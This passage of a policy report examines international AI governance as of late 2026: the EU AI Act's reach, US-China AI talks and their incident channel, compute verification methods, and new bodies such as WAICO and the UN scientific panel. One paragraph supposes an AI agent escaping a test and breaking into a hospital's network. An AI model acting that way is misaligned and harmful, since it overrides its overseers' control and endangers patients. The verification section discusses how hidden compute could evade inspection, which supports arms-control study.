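The race model from the first section fits Europe better than the United States. A government that stays lax only because it fears its rivals should welcome an international agreement. In the Action Plan, however, the Trump administration complains that "too many" international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". In 1983, by contrast, Congress wanted other countries to match American rules on bank capital. Washington now seems to want fewer rules than the race model assumes, whatever other countries do.

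Other causes contributed alongside competition. Kraus points to industry lobbying and a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. Companies have an interest in telling ministers that a rule will help foreign rivals, and Mistral's co-founder had that interest in 2023. The argument may still be right, but the fact that an official repeats it is weak evidence for it.

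### Has anyone copied Brussels?

Chatham House researchers conclude that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI. They argue that the EU has few frontier companies and little chip manufacturing, so other governments see it as regulating an industry it does not have. Many countries that seemed likely to copy the EU's rules have chosen lighter rules or closer relations with Washington or Beijing, partly because they want investment more than a model law.

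South Korea is the best case against this conclusion. The law its parliament passed in December 2024 resembles the AI Act in outline, with extra duties for uses that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, and labels for AI-generated content. But as Kraus notes, some commentators call it "far more innovation-friendly compared to the EU AI Act", so South Korea adopted the general design without much of the burden. Similar rules are not proof of copying either, since China required labels on synthetic content almost four years before the EU's labelling duty applied. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use.

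The effect on companies may be stronger than the effect on governments. A company can add a label or switch off a feature for European users alone, but it trains a frontier model once. If the AI Office makes a developer test that model more thoroughly or protect its weights better, users in Brazil and Japan benefit too, even without new laws there. The duties on general-purpose models are therefore the part of the Act most likely to spread this way, and they are also the part the EU did not postpone. Most major AI companies have signed the Code of Practice.

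The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe and being allowed to. The American directive of June 2026 exposed a limit that does not arise for cars or chemicals. If Washington bars foreigners from the strongest models, their developers have no European sales of those models to lose, so the EU's main threat, closing its market, has no force. The EU has also been enforcing its rules for only four months, without a fine, which is too short a time to tell whether the Brussels effect will occur.

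### What there would be to export

When OECD members agreed on laboratory rules in 1981, they could borrow principles that an American regulator had published five years earlier. Negotiators trying to do the same for frontier AI in December 2026 would have less domestic regulation to draw on.

AI rules are least mature in the United States, which has the largest AI industry. The federal government relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, and only a few states have binding laws. China's measures are binding but cover only services offered to the public. The EU has enacted its rules, but its inspectors have not yet used their powers to penalise anyone.

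The rules are binding, but some are more precise than others. An inspector can check whether a developer has published a summary of its training data. It takes judgement to decide whether the developer has done enough about the risk of losing control of a model, and the EU leaves that judgement largely to a voluntary code, while the American states leave it largely to each company's own safety framework. An international agreement could probably include the duties to write such a framework and report serious incidents, because European and American law already require both. Negotiators could not take an agreed level of acceptable risk from domestic law, because no jurisdiction has set one.

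Governments have revised their AI rules quickly, sometimes adding requirements and sometimes delaying them. China added a second set of rules within months of its first. The EU added duties for general-purpose models while the AI Act was still a draft, then postponed other duties before they applied. A treaty that copied the Act's high-risk chapter in 2024 would have bound its members to a timetable that the EU abandoned two years later.

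Regulation covers the main AI developers better than the lack of a US federal law suggests. The AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, and US state laws apply to the largest American ones. But all three jurisdictions have a gap in the period before release. China's measures apply only once the public can use a service, the AI Act exempts research, and the American early-access scheme is voluntary. A treaty that copied today's rules would have the same gap, unless the European Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic establishes that a developer is responsible for what its models do during a test.

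## US-China talks and the new international AI bodies

The United States and China have negotiated over AI even though neither has a comprehensive national law on frontier AI. Since 2023 they have issued a statement about nuclear weapons, begun a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. A government can do almost everything they have put in writing without a law that binds AI companies. In July 2026 China founded an international AI organisation, and the UN held its first meeting of all member states on governing AI.

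### Three years of talks

President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, and their governments announced a channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. Officials met once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, describes that meeting as in-depth and constructive. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former American official who worked on China, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different ideas of the agenda.

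In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) explains that even this statement, which few people would oppose, was hard to get because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. The statement doesn't define human control, so an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy it.

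The second round of talks never took place because the Trump administration did not schedule one in 2025. Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", while Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Chinese ministry's statement did not mention a protocol.

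The US-China dialogue on AI began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Xi visited Washington, and each government published a list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI".

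Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what the two sides would tell each other. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

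Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. In Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but the account presents this as his own position and does not list it among the agreed items.

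The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. The written statements from Shenzhen contain neither version, so outsiders can't tell which one Xi accepted, if either.

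| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Reported, but not confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | A channel for consultation on AI | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors (US) |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue's purpose and a channel for incidents | Agreement to say "super intelligence" (US) |
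| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No matching statement on AI | Minimum guardrails (press report); human involvement in military decisions (US) |

The items both sides confirmed are modest, and three years of meetings have done little to make them more specific. The 2023 channel and the 2026 dialogue have much the same purpose. The incident channel is new, but the nuclear statement is no more exact than it was in Lima. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who still valued the September summit for creating working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Regular meetings could also prevent a repeat of Geneva, if officials settle the agenda beforehand.

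### Promises that need no new law

Governments can limit their own armed forces without mature AI regulation. A president can order commanders to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches, and China's leadership can do the same. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, Trump could also carry out the American half of the bargain by order. He or a successor could reverse it the same way, since no statute would prevent it.

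The incident channel needs little more than staff and a secure line, but it will be much less useful without domestic laws that require companies to report incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. Washington can warn Beijing within minutes if the company has reported the break-in to Washington. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state, but Congress has not passed a law requiring them to tell the federal government. Beijing might therefore hear about the break-in from the hospital before it hears from Washington.

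The protocol that Bessent described in May would require far more. To keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, both governments would have to control what private companies release and how well they guard their models' weights. Trump's June order on early access to frontier models expressly rules out compulsory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note, so under that order the president could not promise that American companies would hold back a dangerous model. Washington can use export law to keep foreigners from accessing a model, as it did in June with two Anthropic models, but that law doesn't cover American criminals.

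China would have a different problem. According to Fudan's account, Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, which has made them popular with developers around the world. Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can take them back. A serious promise about non-state actors would therefore require Beijing to stop its companies from publishing their most capable models, which would do some harm to an industry that it wants other countries to rely on.

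R. David Edelman, who took part with Hass in seven years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, writes in *From Geneva* that private companies and academics invented modern AI and that no state has a monopoly on it. The order of the agreements so far fits that observation. The two presidents issued the nuclear statement when neither country had a general AI law, and better laws would not have helped them write it. But they could not have confidently promised that companies would obey limits on training or release.

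Edelman thinks the two countries talk out of mutual interest, since they don't trust each other. Both fear that AI could help non-state groups with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Tsinghua University's CISS argues that Beijing hasn't yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, so American officials shape most accounts of it. This may explain why so many of the reported commitments come from Bessent.

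### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking a rival's compliance into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the computing work a country declares is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Suppose both countries banned training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A company with 10,000 AI chips reports that it used them for 30 days only to answer customers' questions, for a total of 240,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). Power meter readings suggest a total of 290,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 50,000 unreported chip-days come to about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, enough for a banned run.

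The meters would have to be accurate, because an error of 10% would amount to 29,000 chip-days, or about 10^24 operations, which could hide a run right at the limit. They also wouldn't cover data centres that the inspectors didn't know about.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence, and think that each could eventually verify compliance without the others:

1. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips do.
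2. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signals, as in the example, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could look for violations themselves.

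The last three methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. For example, a Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run would need protection from the government that had ordered it. The three technical methods could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade them until researchers solve several open problems. Some existing chips might also need to be replaced.

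Even with good verification technology, each side would have reasons to refuse verification. Inspectors who can check a model may also be able to steal it, and the White House already accuses groups based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. American officials also want to keep their lead, which inspections might expose or shrink. China would have to trust monitoring equipment in chips that American companies design. According to Fudan's account, American export rules issued in January 2026 require some advanced chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China, which has raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access.

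Baker and colleagues propose a bargain that could interest both countries. The United States blocks chip sales to whole countries partly because it can't see how buyers use the chips. If it could check their use, it could sell more chips to China and still guard against military projects. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department instead tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

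Inspection would also need domestic law, because private companies own most of the buildings that inspectors would visit. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass the law that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI data centres, which hold many trade secrets. Negotiators could agree on the principle of inspection first, but a state that ratified before it had such a law would be unable to meet its treaty obligations, as the United States was for a year and a half.

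Baker and colleagues expect that an attack or a near miss could change the politics quickly, and cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their view is close to Leicht's, but they add that verification tools take years to build, so governments that wait for a crisis to start building them would have an agreement they couldn't verify.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

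China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish it. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Most of the founders have no general law on AI.

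The organisation's purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). That purpose is too general for a country to be found in breach of it. China's foreign ministry has stressed a different aim, giving poorer countries a larger share of AI's benefits. A government with no frontier developer to regulate may have more reason to join for help with computing and training than for a safety rule.

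The treaty is too new to have been revised, and the organisation has produced little so far. At the conference after the signing, China's economic planning agency published a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security, but the plan was China's, not the organisation's. Membership is the larger weakness, since the United States did not join and China is the only signatory with several leading frontier developers.

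The United States has set up its own group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting AI-led growth. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica sets limits on frontier models. If both go on to write technical standards, they could repeat the dispute over genetically modified crops, in which Europe and the United States each took their rules to the forum that suited them.

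### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has tried to include all countries. In 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 members come from all the UN's regions.

The panel presented its first report to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. It found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. Governments have no procedure for turning the UN panel's findings into law. The ozone treaties also kept their scientific panels out of the final decision,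 but they gave governments a procedure for turning findings into binding limits within months.

All 193 member states could attend the Dialogue, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group consulted to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This resembles the New Delhi Declaration, which most countries could endorse because it asked little of developers. At the July meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a global fund for AI, among other initiatives (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In separate UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons but did not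 decide whether the rules will be binding.

The United States attended the Dialogue but sent a White House adviser, who spoke about growth and adopting AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the same day he discussed guardrails with Xi (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The administration is willing to discuss particular dangers with Beijing, but it opposes any body that might regulate American companies.

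According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A bilateral agreement with working inspections could cover around nine-tenths of that capacity, while a UN agreement that included neither country would cover little of it. The other 191 states would still be affected by whatever the two decided, which is a good argument for keeping the Dialogue going. So far the General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.
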